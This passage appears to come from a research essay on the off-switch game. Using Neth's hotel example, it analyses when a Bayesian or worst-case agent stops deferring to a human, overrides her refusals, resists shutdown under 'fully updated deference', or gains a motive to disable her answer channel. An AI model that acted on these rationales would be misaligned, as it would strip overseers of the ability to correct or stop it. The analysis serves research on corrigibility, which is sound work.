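At ε = 1%, the probability of a correct refusal is 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, and the probability of a mistaken one is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. After a refusal, the probability that the hotel is good is therefore 0.009/0.108, or 8.3%. A good hotel is worth 45 on average and a bad one −5, so booking after the refusal is worth about −0.8, and Rob obeys. At ε = 2%, booking is worth about +2.8, and he would rather override her.

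| ε | Chance that the hotel is good after a "no" | Value of booking after a "no" | Rob's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −5 | obey |
| 1% | 8.3% | −0.8 | obey |
| 2% | 15.5% | +2.8 | override |
| 5% | 32% | +11.1 | override |
| 10% | 50% | +20 | override |

The change comes at 1.2%, the same threshold at which Rob stops asking. Deferring differs from booking at once only when Alice says no, because Rob books after a "yes" either way. So whenever acting is the best alternative, Δ is the probability of a "no" times the loss avoided by obeying it. At ε = 1%, that is 0.108 × 0.833 = 0.09, which matches the formula. An agent benefits from asking only if it would obey a refusal.

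This limits what a designer gains by requiring Rob to ask. Neth distinguishes deferring, which binds Rob to the answer, from hearing the answer and then choosing. At ε = 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing the answer is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book no matter what Alice says. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that Rob doesn't object to listening.

### Losing trust in the human

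Over many decisions, the spread of the prior over ε does matter, because each answer is also evidence about how often Alice errs. Suppose Rob is 90% sure that she never errs and thinks there is a 10% chance that she errs one time in ten. His mean estimate of ε is 1%, so he asks about the first hotel and obeys if she refuses.

But the refusal also makes Alice look less reliable. Rob expects an Alice who never errs to refuse 10% of hotels, and one who errs one time in ten to refuse 18%. After one refusal, his probability that she is the unreliable kind rises from 10% to 17%, and her expected error rate rises from 1% to 1.7%. Rob then books the next hotel of this type without asking her.

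An approval raises Rob's trust in Alice much less than a refusal lowers it, because he expected her to approve. If her first answer is a "yes", his estimate of her error rate falls only from 1% to 0.92%. After an initial refusal, he would need four approvals to bring the estimate back under the threshold, and he won't get them if he has stopped asking. Even if Rob's prior over hotels is right and Alice never errs, she has a 34% chance of refusing at least one of the first four bookings, which is enough to make him stop asking. If Rob plans ahead, he might keep asking for a while, provided enough bookings remain to make it worth learning how reliable she is.

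A wrong prior over hotels can give Rob a lasting distrust of Alice. Suppose Alice dislikes 40% of these hotels and tells Rob whenever she dislikes one, whether or not he asks. Rob remains certain that she dislikes only 10%. After 20 hotels and eight complaints, he is 80% sure that she is the unreliable kind. After 40 hotels and 16 complaints, he is 99% sure, although she has been right every time.

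If Rob's prior covers every error rate up to 50%, he eventually settles on 37.5%. At that rate, he expects Alice to complain about 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 40% of hotels, which matches what he observes, but he believes that 84% of her complaints are mistakes.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the truth lies outside the model, a Bayesian's beliefs end up within a certain set of possibilities. The set may have more than one member, and the beliefs may never settle within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, gave conditions under which the posterior concentrates on the possibilities with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a model predicts the data than the true distribution would. A misspecified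 agent therefore moves towards its best available predictor, which can still lead to bad decisions, as it does for Rob.

People seem prone to something similar. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model agents who judge a source's accuracy by comparing its reports with their own reasoning. Small biases in that reasoning can produce large differences in which sources they trust, and may leave them overconfident in their own judgement.

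Letting Rob doubt his view of hotels isn't enough to fix this. If Alice dislikes a share p of hotels and errs at a rate ε, she complains about p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε of them. This is 40% if p is 10% and ε is 37.5%, if p is 30% and ε is 25%, or if p is 40% and ε is zero. Rob can never tell these cases apart from complaints alone, so his final opinion depends on his prior. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about how signals relate to the truth can leave two people with substantially different beliefs after unlimited evidence.

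Rob could learn more by asking about each hotel twice. If Alice made independent mistakes 37.5% of the time, she would contradict herself about 47% of the time. If she never contradicts herself, her complaints can't be random slips. She could still be consistently mistaken, for example about where the hotels are, and Rob couldn't tell that apart from a taste he didn't expect.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) addresses consistent mistakes by modelling what the human believes she is seeing. It cites an experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour because they thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A system with an accurate model of their beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping, which is what they wanted.

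Lang and Forré prove that such a model identifies the human's goals if her beliefs about what she observes span all the combinations of features that can occur. They also show that an inexact model is enough if it can represent every goal and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and they tentatively propose building such models from existing AI systems. For corrigibility, though, a more detailed model of Alice's false beliefs has a drawback. Rob overrides her because he can explain her refusal without changing his plan, and the added detail gives him more such explanations.

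### Robots that infer preferences from orders

Milli and colleagues studied a robot that uses a human's orders to infer what she wants, and also tested how well it performs when its model is wrong. In their simulations, the robot chooses among ten actions, each described by ten features. The human's utility is a weighted sum of the features. The robot estimates the weights, then takes the action with the highest estimated utility.

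"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares two ways for a robot to estimate the weights in a human's reward function. A Bayesian robot uses the mean of its posterior, which is optimal if its model is right. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores its prior and uses the weights that make the human's orders most probable.

Misjudging how noisy the human's orders are does not change the maximum-likelihood robot's behavior. The error scales all its estimated weights by the same factor, so it ranks the actions as before. The same error can change the Bayesian robot's behavior, because the noise level determines how much the orders count against its prior. In the hotel example, a "no" is more probable for a bad hotel than for a good one at any error rate below 50%, so a maximum-likelihood Rob would read it as a sign of a bad hotel and obey. The Bayesian Rob overrides Alice when the error rate is above 1.2%.

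Milli and colleagues also proved that the maximum-likelihood robot follows the human's first order if any robot that acts on estimated weights would follow it. They suggest that an approximation may be preferable to the optimal policy because it tolerates more error. But a robot that ignores its prior discards any real knowledge the prior contains. Its early obedience also fades as its estimates improve, and it comes to comply only with orders it considers best.

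Errors about what the human cares about have a different effect. When the robot tracked irrelevant features as well as the real ones, it obeyed more than it would have with the right model, and it still served her better than a blindly obedient robot. When it left out features that mattered, it obeyed less, and a blindly obedient robot could have served her better. For example, a robot might think people choose hotels on price alone. It would then rate either the cheapest or the most expensive hotel as best, depending on whether it thinks people like low or high prices. If someone orders a mid-priced hotel because it is quiet, the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake.

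Their safeguard is a trial period in which the robot always obeys while it tests for missing features. For each of its first ten orders, the robot checks whether it would have chosen the same action after hearing only that order. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features nearly always would, so a low rate of agreement suggests that some are missing. In the simulations, adding the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

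Carey's robot that can't tell two actions apart would pass this test. Carey concludes more generally that an agent protected against some kinds of misspecification remains incorrigible with respect to the others. Rob would also pass a test that compared the predicted and actual frequency of Alice's complaints, because his mistaken error rate of 37.5% fits the actual frequency exactly.

### Fully updated deference

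So far, Alice's answers have been Rob's only source of information about her. A more capable agent could learn what people want by watching them, and then it might not need their answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose an AI has three equally likely theories of what people want. Acting on the right theory is worth 100 and acting on a wrong one is worth 0. If the AI lets people switch it off, they pursue their goals themselves, less skillfully, and achieve a value of 60. Acting on a guess is worth about 33 on average, so the AI prefers to be switched off. This is the standard argument for making an AI uncertain about its goal.

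*Problem of fully updated deference* adds the option for the AI to stay on, observe people until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory. In the example, this option is worth 100 minus the value lost by learning, so the AI resists shutdown if that loss is less than 40. The AI has a reason to keep itself running even before it has learned anything, provided it can foresee that it will know enough later.

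A designer might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn which theory is right by watching people. Yudkowsky objects that people would then have to behave in much the same way under every theory and still achieve good results under all of them. A more capable AI could probably find something that did even better under all of them. If no observation could show which theory was right, the AI would average over the remaining theories and act as if it had a fixed goal.

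Researchers still seem to lack an agent that expects its own final conclusion to be wrong, even after taking that expectation into account. Yudkowsky compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which an excellent predictor has told a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the fatal one. Some decision theories can represent the puzzle, but nobody has turned it into a design for a corrigible agent.

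If one of the AI's three theories is right, people benefit from its resistance, getting nearly 100 instead of 60. The resistance is dangerous if all three are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, imagines an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. Once it has asked for their favourite colour and learned that it is red, it no longer needs them.

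The same post includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game paper. Russell replied that the paperclip example depends on a prior that gives every other goal a probability of zero, which no designer should use. He said an AI that starts with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating once it expects that learning more won't be worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He believes that by then, every rule anyone knows how to write down would have led it to a goal far from what people want.

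Russell also argued that a slight error would be tolerable. If the AI gives people 99.9% of what it would have given them with the right final goal, they are still far better off than without the AI. That seems correct, but it only supports trusting the AI's goal and doesn't show that the AI would be corrigible. The AI resists shutdown whether its goal is 0.1% wrong or completely wrong, so people can't use the off switch to find out which.

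Russell also replies that "keep observing" is an action the AI could propose. Unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the off-switch theorem gives the AI a reason to let people veto it. This works if people's answers are perfectly reliable. But an AI will usually think that observing a little longer is very unlikely to do harm, so even a tiny error rate in those answers could stop it from asking.

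Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct. A wider prior makes this less likely, but Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, which would need to be free of serious mistakes. Even a prior that includes the truth may not be enough. When Rob doubts both his view of hotels and Alice's reliability, the complaints fit several explanations equally well, and he may still settle on the wrong one. Russell's replies deal with priors that leave out the truth, so they don't resolve this difficulty.

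### How brittle is Bayesian learning?

Small errors in a model can also change how an agent interprets evidence. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, found that Bayesian methods are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. They also found that with continuous measurements, two people whose models are arbitrarily close can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, however much of it there is.

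In one of their examples, a statistician wants to estimate the average of an unknown distribution of numbers between 0 and 1 from a single observation, 0.5. Under a simple model, the estimate is also 0.5. A slightly different model makes observations in a tiny gap around 0.5 a billion times less likely under every candidate distribution except those with an average very close to 1. The total variation distance between the two models is at most proportional to the width of the gap, so it can be arbitrarily small. But the observation falls inside the gap, which all but rules out every candidate with the gap, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

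Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but think it has little practical relevance. The extreme models have gaps exactly where the data turned out to be, and nobody could know beforehand where to put them. In one of their examples, the data are four numbers between 0.15 and 0.40, and an ordinary analysis gives an estimate of 0.26. Adding suitable gaps can push the estimate close to 1, even though a distribution centred there would produce four such low numbers with a probability of about 10⁻³⁸. They say any statistician would reject such a model.

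Owhadi and colleagues reply that anyone who tests an analysis against the worst prior in a set must choose that prior after seeing the data, so this objection would rule out all such tests. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, regarded the challenge to Bayesian inference as unanswered. Evans writes in *Review of "Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas"* that the result depends on which priors one considers and how one measures robustness.

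Wallstrom and Higdon seem right about accidental errors, which would hardly ever match the data in this way. The off-switch game also has only two possible answers, so it is one of the cases the theorem classes as robust. But a small error can still change what the agent does. Raising ε from 1% to 2% changes the probability of a "no" by only 0.8 percentage points, but it makes Rob override the human instead of obeying. Rob expects few refusals, so a small absolute error in the probability of a mistaken refusal is large relative to the total probability of a refusal.

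Owhadi and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't need gaps, and it applies more directly to an agent that learns from people over a long time. They suppose that the statistician knows the probability of each observation only to within a factor γ. In their example, the highest estimate consistent with the statistician's assumptions starts at 50%, and after n observations it is

1 / (1 + γ^(−2n)).

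If γ is exactly 1, every candidate distribution makes the data equally likely, so the estimate is perfectly robust but the statistician learns nothing. If γ is 1.1, an error of about 10% per observation, the highest possible estimate reaches 99% after 25 observations. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict, since evidence can change an agent's mind only if how the agent interprets it matters. Errors compound this quickly only if they are all in the same direction. Independent errors rarely are, but an agent with one false assumption about a person may misread everything she says in the same direction.

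## Worst-case decision rules in the off-switch game

A Bayesian Rob acts on a weighted average over all the ways Alice might answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for agents that are robust to a class of human policies, which points to a different approach, but they don't specify the class or define "robust". Later versions of the game mostly kept using probabilities. Dable-Heath and colleagues, for example, give the human a fixed probability of acting rationally. The obvious way to avoid probabilities is to list the ways Alice might behave and judge each of Rob's options by its worst result across that list.

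### Ellsberg's urns

Decision theorists developed that rule to explain a betting puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg posed in 1961. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each red or black, but you aren't told how many of each. You win $100 if you correctly name the colour of a ball drawn at random. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than urn B.

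No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain these preferences. Someone who would rather bet on black from urn A than from urn B must think that urn B gives black less than half the time. If she also prefers urn A when betting on red, she must think that urn B gives red less than half the time. These beliefs are inconsistent because the two probabilities must add up to one. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey the large experimental literature that followed.

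Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that people know too little about urn B to form one prior, so they consider a set of priors and value each bet by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. If the share of red balls could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour from urn B guarantees an average of only $30, while a bet on urn A guarantees $50. In symbols, the value of an option f is

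V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where C is the uncertainty set and u is the utility function. The agent picks the option with the highest V. This is the worst-case rule, or maxmin expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on an agent's preferences. Most of these are standard, but two are not:

- They weaken Independence. Mixing the same third option into two others must preserve the preference between them only if the third option has the same odds whatever the state of the world.
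- They add uncertainty aversion. If two options are equally good, a mixture of them with known odds is at least as good as either. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose a colour has a 50% chance of winning from urn B, whatever is in it.

An agent meets all the conditions if and only if it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. Unless the agent is indifferent between everything, its preferences determine that set uniquely. The theorem doesn't establish which set is sensible, so anyone who builds such an agent has to choose one.

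Gilboa and Schmeidler connect their result to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 thought a minimax solution generally reasonable when the prior is unknown or doesn't exist. (Minimax regret, which compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight, is a different rule.)

### Doubt about the human's answer

None of these authors discusses Neth's hotel, so I calculated the figures from here on using Neth's numbers. Suppose Alice has answered 100 earlier questions, all correctly. With 95% confidence, this rules out an error rate above 3%, so Rob's uncertainty set is every ε from 0 to 3%.

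Asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which has a minimum of 39.27 at ε = 3%. Booking is worth 40 whatever Alice would have said. Under the worst-case rule, Rob therefore books without asking.

A Bayesian Rob with the same evidence asks. If he starts out treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, his expected error rate after 100 correct answers is 1/102, or just under 1%, and his Δ is about 0.1. He would have started asking after 81 correct answers. The worst-case Rob needs about 245, because he waits until the top of his range of error rates falls below 1.2%.

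Adding policies to the class can lower the value of deferring but never the value of acting, which doesn't depend on the human's policy. A worst-case agent that guards against more kinds of human behaviour therefore has less reason to defer, which counts against the suggestion that began the section. If the class includes every possible policy, in the worst case Alice approves all the bad hotels and none of the good ones, and deferring guarantees only −0.5.

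Rob's choice depends on which kinds of mistakes the class allows, as well as on the size of the class. Suppose he knows that Alice is noisily rational, so that her mistakes mostly concern close calls, and that the noise β may be anything from 0 to 5. Asking then guarantees about 40.2, so Rob asks, even though at β = 5 Alice misjudges 6% of hotels, twice the error rate that stopped him from asking before.

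### Doubt about the agent's own estimate

Now suppose that Alice's answers are correct, but Rob doubts his prior over hotels. Robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate bad data and wrong assumptions, offers a convenient uncertainty set for this case. A contamination set contains every distribution of the form

(1 − η)P + ηQ,

where P is the nominal prior, η is a small share, and Q can be any distribution within stated limits. The agent trusts most of its prior and leaves the rest open. (Gilboa and Schmeidler cite related work by Huber and Strassen, who in 1973 studied how to test one set of distributions against another.)

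Let η be 1%, and let Q include outcomes as bad as −1,000. The booking might use up money that Alice needs for an operation, for example. Rob's two main options then compare as follows:

1. In the worst case for booking, all of the 1% lies at −1,000. Booking guarantees 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 29.6.
2. If Rob asks, Alice rejects any booking that would harm her, so the worst the 1% can bring is 0. Asking guarantees 0.99 × 40.5 + 0 = 40.095, or about 40.1.
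3. Δ is therefore about 10.5, compared with 0.5 under the nominal prior.

A 1% doubt about the prior has multiplied the incentive to ask by about 21.

As long as the answers are correct and asking is free, the sign of Δ doesn't depend on the set of priors. Deferring is then at least as good as acting or switching off under every prior, so its lowest expected value over the set is at least as high as theirs. The off-switch theorem therefore also holds for an agent that uses the worst-case rule and is bound by the answer.

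### Both doubts together

If Rob has both doubts, asking no longer protects him completely, because Alice may approve a disaster by mistake. At an error rate of 3%, the 1% chance of a −1,000 outcome reduces the value of asking by 0.01 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 0.3. Asking then guarantees 0.99 × 39.27 − 0.3, or about 38.6, while booking still guarantees 29.6, so Δ is about 9.0.

Write ē for the highest error rate in the set and −M for the worst outcome. As long as booking is still better than switching off, the general formula for Neth's Rob is

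Δ = (1 − η)(0.5 − 41ē) + ηM(1 − ē).

The term (1 − η)(0.5 − 41ē) is the old incentive, slightly scaled down, and even a little doubt about Alice's answers makes it negative. The term ηM(1 − ē) is the part of the possible disaster that the agent avoids by asking, since it is then exposed only to the share that Alice wrongly approves. The agent therefore has less reason to defer when it doubts Alice's signal and more reason when it doubts its own estimate.

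In this example, the doubt about the estimate is much the stronger of the two. With the 1% contamination, Rob keeps asking until ē reaches about 21%, compared with 1.2% without it. The disaster doesn't have to be enormous either. At ē = 3%, an M of about 75 is enough to make him ask. (At the other extreme, if M is above about 130,000, even asking looks too dangerous and Rob would switch himself off.)

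The contamination also changes what happens at the error rates that Hossain and colleagues and Yan measured in people supervising AI agents. At those rates, the confident Rob never asked. If he takes the measured rates as given but has the contaminated prior, he asks in all three cases:

| | Δ, nominal prior | Δ, 1% contamination down to −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | −3.2 | 1.4 |
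| Hossain and colleagues, best interface | −5.4 | 2.3 |
| Yan, approval of every action | −2.1 | 3.9 |

The better interface now strengthens Rob's incentive instead of weakening it. Δ is now only about four times as sensitive to false rejections as to false approvals, down from 81 times, because a false approval might let a disaster through. These figures assume that people would miss a disaster as often as they missed the unsafe proposals in the studies.

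Neth's orange-sky example showed that scaling up every gain and loss doesn't make Rob more careful. The designer can make Rob more careful by using a contamination set to represent the possibility that an irreversible plan could go far worse than the prior allows.

### The multiplier rule

A contamination set has a hard edge. A model inside it counts fully, and a model just outside it doesn't count at all. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule with a gradual penalty instead. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes it as a game against Nature, who picks the probabilities to hurt the agent but must pay more for models further from the nominal one. The distance is relative entropy, another name for Kullback–Leibler divergence, and θ is its price:

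V(f) = min over p of E_p[u(f)] + θ R(p‖q).

Here q is the nominal model and R(p‖q) is the relative entropy of p from q. A high θ means the agent trusts its nominal model. As θ approaches infinity, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

The minimum has a simple formula, which Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, derive for general distributions. For a list of outcomes it takes four steps:

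1. Let outcome i have value vᵢ and nominal probability qᵢ. Nature chooses probabilities pᵢ to minimise Σpᵢvᵢ + θΣpᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).
2. The best choice for Nature is pᵢ = qᵢ exp(−vᵢ/θ)/Z, which raises the probability of bad outcomes and lowers that of good ones.
3. Z is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one, so Z = E[exp(−V/θ)] under the nominal model, where V now stands for the value of the outcome.
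4. It follows that log(pᵢ/qᵢ) = −vᵢ/θ − log Z. Putting this into the first step cancels the vᵢ terms and leaves −θ log Z.

The value of an option is therefore −θ log E[exp(−V/θ)]. If V has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2θ), so the agent subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance.

Control engineers already used the formula as risk-sensitive control. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, linked it to worst-case design. Among the controllers that keep a loop's H-infinity norm below a given bound, the one that maximises a certain entropy integral is also the optimal risk-sensitive controller in the long run. The multiplier rule is therefore related to H-infinity design.

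With correct answers, the rule gives these values for Neth's hotel:

| θ | Chance that Alice dislikes the hotel, in Nature's model for booking | Booking | Asking | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (full trust) | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 15% | 35.9 | 36.6 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 40% | 22.3 | 24.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 63% | 13.0 | 16.1 | 3.1 |

Rob's incentive to ask again grows as he trusts the model less, but only modestly. Relative entropy is infinite for any model that gives probability to something the nominal model rules out, so Nature can't use such a model without incurring an infinite penalty. Rob's nominal prior gives no probability to outcomes below −10, so an outcome of −1,000 has no effect on the multiplier rule. The rule protects him against wrong odds but not against a disaster that his prior leaves out, which is the case that worried Yudkowsky. A contamination set can cover that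 case if someone bounds how bad the disaster could be.

### Where the doubt lies

Hansen and Sargent distinguish doubt about the prior over a family of models from doubt about what each model predicts, and they penalize each separately. In the hotel example, the prior is Rob's belief about U, and the prediction is how Alice will answer for a given U. Suppose Rob's nominal model gives Alice a 1% error rate, and θ is 20 for whichever part he doubts. The table compares the results with those from the uncertainty sets.

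| What Rob doubts | Δ, uncertainty sets | Δ, multiplier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Alice's answers | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| His estimate of U | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Both | 9.0 | 1.4 |

The two methods use different nominal error rates and very different assumptions about what might be wrong, but they give the same sign in every case. For the same θ, whether Rob asks depends on which half of his model he distrusts.

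The drop to −2.3 comes from a rather implausible model of Alice. Rejecting the best hotels does the most damage, so in the worst-case model she turns down a hotel worth 90 nearly half the time, but one worth 20 less than 3% of the time. A noisily rational person would reject the better hotel less often. The entropy penalty measures only how far a model is from the nominal one, regardless of which mistakes people tend to make.

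### Choosing the set

Under these rules, the designer chooses a set or a value of θ instead of a prior, and the agent's choice can depend entirely on what the designer picks. For example, raising the upper bound on ε from 1% to 3% is enough to stop Rob from asking.

Designers usually use the evidence to decide which alternative models to guard against. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) surrounds the nominal model with others that would be hard to tell apart from it with limited data. One version of the problem caps relative entropy, making it a case of maxmin expected utility. In that version, the penalty parameter θ is a Lagrange multiplier, equal to the rate at which the guaranteed value falls as the cap rises. A designer can therefore set the cap and work out θ, or set θ and check which cap it implies.

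Economists also estimate θ from behaviour. Strzalecki shows how to measure it from a person's choices, and QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* uses asset prices to estimate it. Neither method helps much with an agent that nobody has built yet. Hansen and Sargent suggest a more useful approach here, which is to vary the penalties, look at the worst-case model each one produces, and ask whether that model deserves concern.

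For the hotel, θ = 20 gives a worst-case model in which Alice dislikes 40% of hotels and the average hotel is worth 9.3 to her. That model is very close to the prior of Russell's doubtful Rob, so choosing θ = 20 amounts to guarding against the chance that the doubtful Rob was right. Whether that is excessive depends on what the confident Rob has seen. With reliable records of 20 similar hotels, he would expect two dislikes under his own prior and eight under the worst-case model, and counting the dislikes would tell the two apart about 95% of the time. A designer with those records should choose a higher θ. At θ = 100, Alice dislikes 15% of hotels in the worst-case model, which 20 records could hardly distinguish from the 10% in the confident Rob's prior.

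Evidence of this kind can't set the limit for rare disasters, because twenty good hotels, or even two hundred, are weak evidence about whether one in a thousand would ruin Alice. The values of η and M in the contamination set are therefore still a matter of judgement, and nearly all of the increase in Δ comes from them.

### Objections to maxmin

Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, objects that these methods are appealing shortcuts, not improvements on decision-making by Savage's axioms, the standard foundation for Bayesian expected utility. The hotel example supports this in one respect, since each choice the worst-case Rob makes is one that a Bayesian with some prior would also make. With the range for ε, he behaves like a Bayesian who is certain that Alice errs 3% of the time. With the contamination set, he behaves like one who gives a 1% probability to an outcome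 of −1,000. A designer could have written that pessimistic prior directly and obtained the same Δ of 10.5.

Hansen and Sargent reply that there can be too many models close to the nominal one for a Bayesian to put a proper prior over them. A designer may be able to say how far wrong the model could be without being able to list the ways. This fairly describes the designers of an off-switch agent, who adopted the approach because they couldn't write down what people want. Even if a perfect Bayesian wouldn't need a worst-case rule, it is a useful shortcut for these designers because it doesn't require a prior over every possible error.

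The Bayesian translation is still a good check on the result. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, compared four economic models used at the European Central Bank. They found that a policy chosen for the worst of the four performed moderately worse in expectation. They then calculated which priors would have justified that policy, and found that those priors strongly favored one type of model. The same check helps in judging Rob's choices. Few people would defend being certain that Alice errs 3% of the time when she has just answered 100 questions correctly, but a 1% chance of an unforeseen disaster is much easier to defend when the plan is drastic and hard to undo.

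Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) raise a more basic objection in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational commits one to behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision or avoiding information. They also deny that the sets of priors in this literature are beliefs in the usual sense. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), they concede that Gilboa, Schmeidler and others exposed important weaknesses in the Bayesian approach, which doesn't specify what makes a belief reasonable or how an agent should form one.

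An engineer might answer that an off-switch agent doesn't have to be fully rational, as long as it errs on the side of safety. That answers the concern about sunk costs fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about aversion to information. A human's "no" is information, and an agent that would rather not hear it is not erring on the side of safety.

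## When a worst-case reasoner refuses to ask

According to Good's theorem, the older result to which the off-switch theorem is related, an agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to avoid free information. Neth sets out what the proof assumes:

- The agent maximises expected utility under a single probability distribution.
- Learning is free. It uses nothing up, and it leaves the agent's options and utilities as they were.
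- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, the standard way of getting from prior to posterior, and will then choose the best option by its new beliefs.
- Exactly one of the possible answers will arrive.

The proof is short:

1. Let f be the option the agent would choose now.
2. The agent can still choose f after any answer. By its new beliefs, its best option is therefore worth at least as much as f.
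3. Take the value of f after each answer and average these values, weighting each by the probability of the answer. The result is the value of f now.
4. Choosing after the answer is therefore worth at least as much as choosing now.

Worst-case rules drop the first premise, and step 3 fails without it. A worst-case agent values f by the least favourable model in its uncertainty set, and that model can differ between a "yes" and a "no". Both answers can therefore lower the value the agent assigns to f, which can't happen with a single distribution. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that Good's theorem fails in this way under the plausible existing rules for imprecise beliefs, although the result depends on how one thinks an agent should handle a sequence of choices.

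### When both answers are bad news

Suppose an action is worth either 30 or −10 with equal probability, and an agent can ask a human which it is. Her answer is right with probability r, but the agent knows only that r is between 0.1 and 0.9.

If the agent acts without asking, it expects 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, whatever r is. If it asks and then decides, it has to judge the action again after her answer:

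- After a "yes", the action is good with probability r, so acting is worth 40r − 10. The worst case is r = 0.1, which gives −6.
- After a "no", the action is good with probability 1 − r, so acting is worth 30 − 40r. The worst case is r = 0.9, which also gives −6.

The agent would stop after either answer and get 0. If it foresees this, it acts without asking and expects 10. It would also give up any amount less than 10 to keep the human from answering, so it has a motive to disable the channel she would answer through.

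Before it hears the answer, the agent knows that the action has exactly a 50% chance of being good. After either answer, that chance could be anything from 10% to 90%. Statisticians call it dilation when every possible answer widens the range of probabilities. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with Good's result.

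*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes an extreme case. An agent has to guess whether Y is 0 or 1. It knows how likely each is and observes a second quantity, X, but knows nothing about how X and Y are related. If it updates every distribution in its set on X, it loses all its information about Y, whatever the value of X. Its minimax choice is then to guess at random. If Y is 1 in 95% of cases, an agent that ignored X would be right 95% of the time, while this one is right half the time.

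Updating every distribution separately is only one option. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) explains that a designer who uses a set of probabilities must choose an updating rule. Some rules produce dilation, and others can produce the opposite problem, contraction, where the range of probabilities narrows whatever the agent learns.

If the agent trusts the human enough, it asks her. When r is between 0.9 and 0.99, acting after a "yes" is worth at least 26 and acting after a "no" is worth −6 at best, so the agent will follow her answer. She says "yes" half the time, so asking guarantees at least 0.5 × 26 = 13, which is better than the 10 it expects from acting without asking.

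A range that reaches down to 10% allows for a human who is reliably wrong. Humans can be, as in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, but the agent can refuse to ask even when the range excludes this. If r is between 50% and 90%, the agent would act after a "yes" and stop after a "no". In the worst case her answers are no better than coin tosses, and following them guarantees only 5, so the agent again acts without asking. With an upper limit of 90%, it asks only if the lower limit is above 75%.

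A Bayesian agent that considers every r from 0.5 to 0.9 equally likely uses the average, 0.7. It would act even after a "no", since acting is then worth 30 − 28 = 2. Hearing the answer therefore makes it neither better nor worse off.

### Two ways to defer

Deferring can mean that the human's answer takes effect automatically, or that the agent hears it and then chooses again. Neth notes that an agent can refuse in either case, but for different reasons. If the answer takes effect automatically, the agent may refuse because the answer could be wrong. If the agent chooses again, it doesn't have to follow a wrong answer, but it may still refuse because it expects the information to make it worse off.

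The Bayesian Rob who puts Alice's error rate at 2% refuses only in the first sense, because he won't commit to following her answer but doesn't mind hearing it.

A worst-case Rob whose range for the error rate is 0 to 3% obeys a "no", because the least favourable model for booking is then the one in which Alice never errs, and booking is worth −5 in that model. He foresees that he will follow her answer, which guarantees 39.27. Booking now guarantees 40, so he prefers not to hear from her and has a reason to stop her from speaking. The Bayesian Rob instead listens to Alice and then overrides her.

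That makes the worst-case Rob safer if he can't block her answer, and possibly more dangerous if he can. He also stops refusing to ask if he doubts his own estimate enough. With the 1% contamination from the previous section, he asks on either reading.

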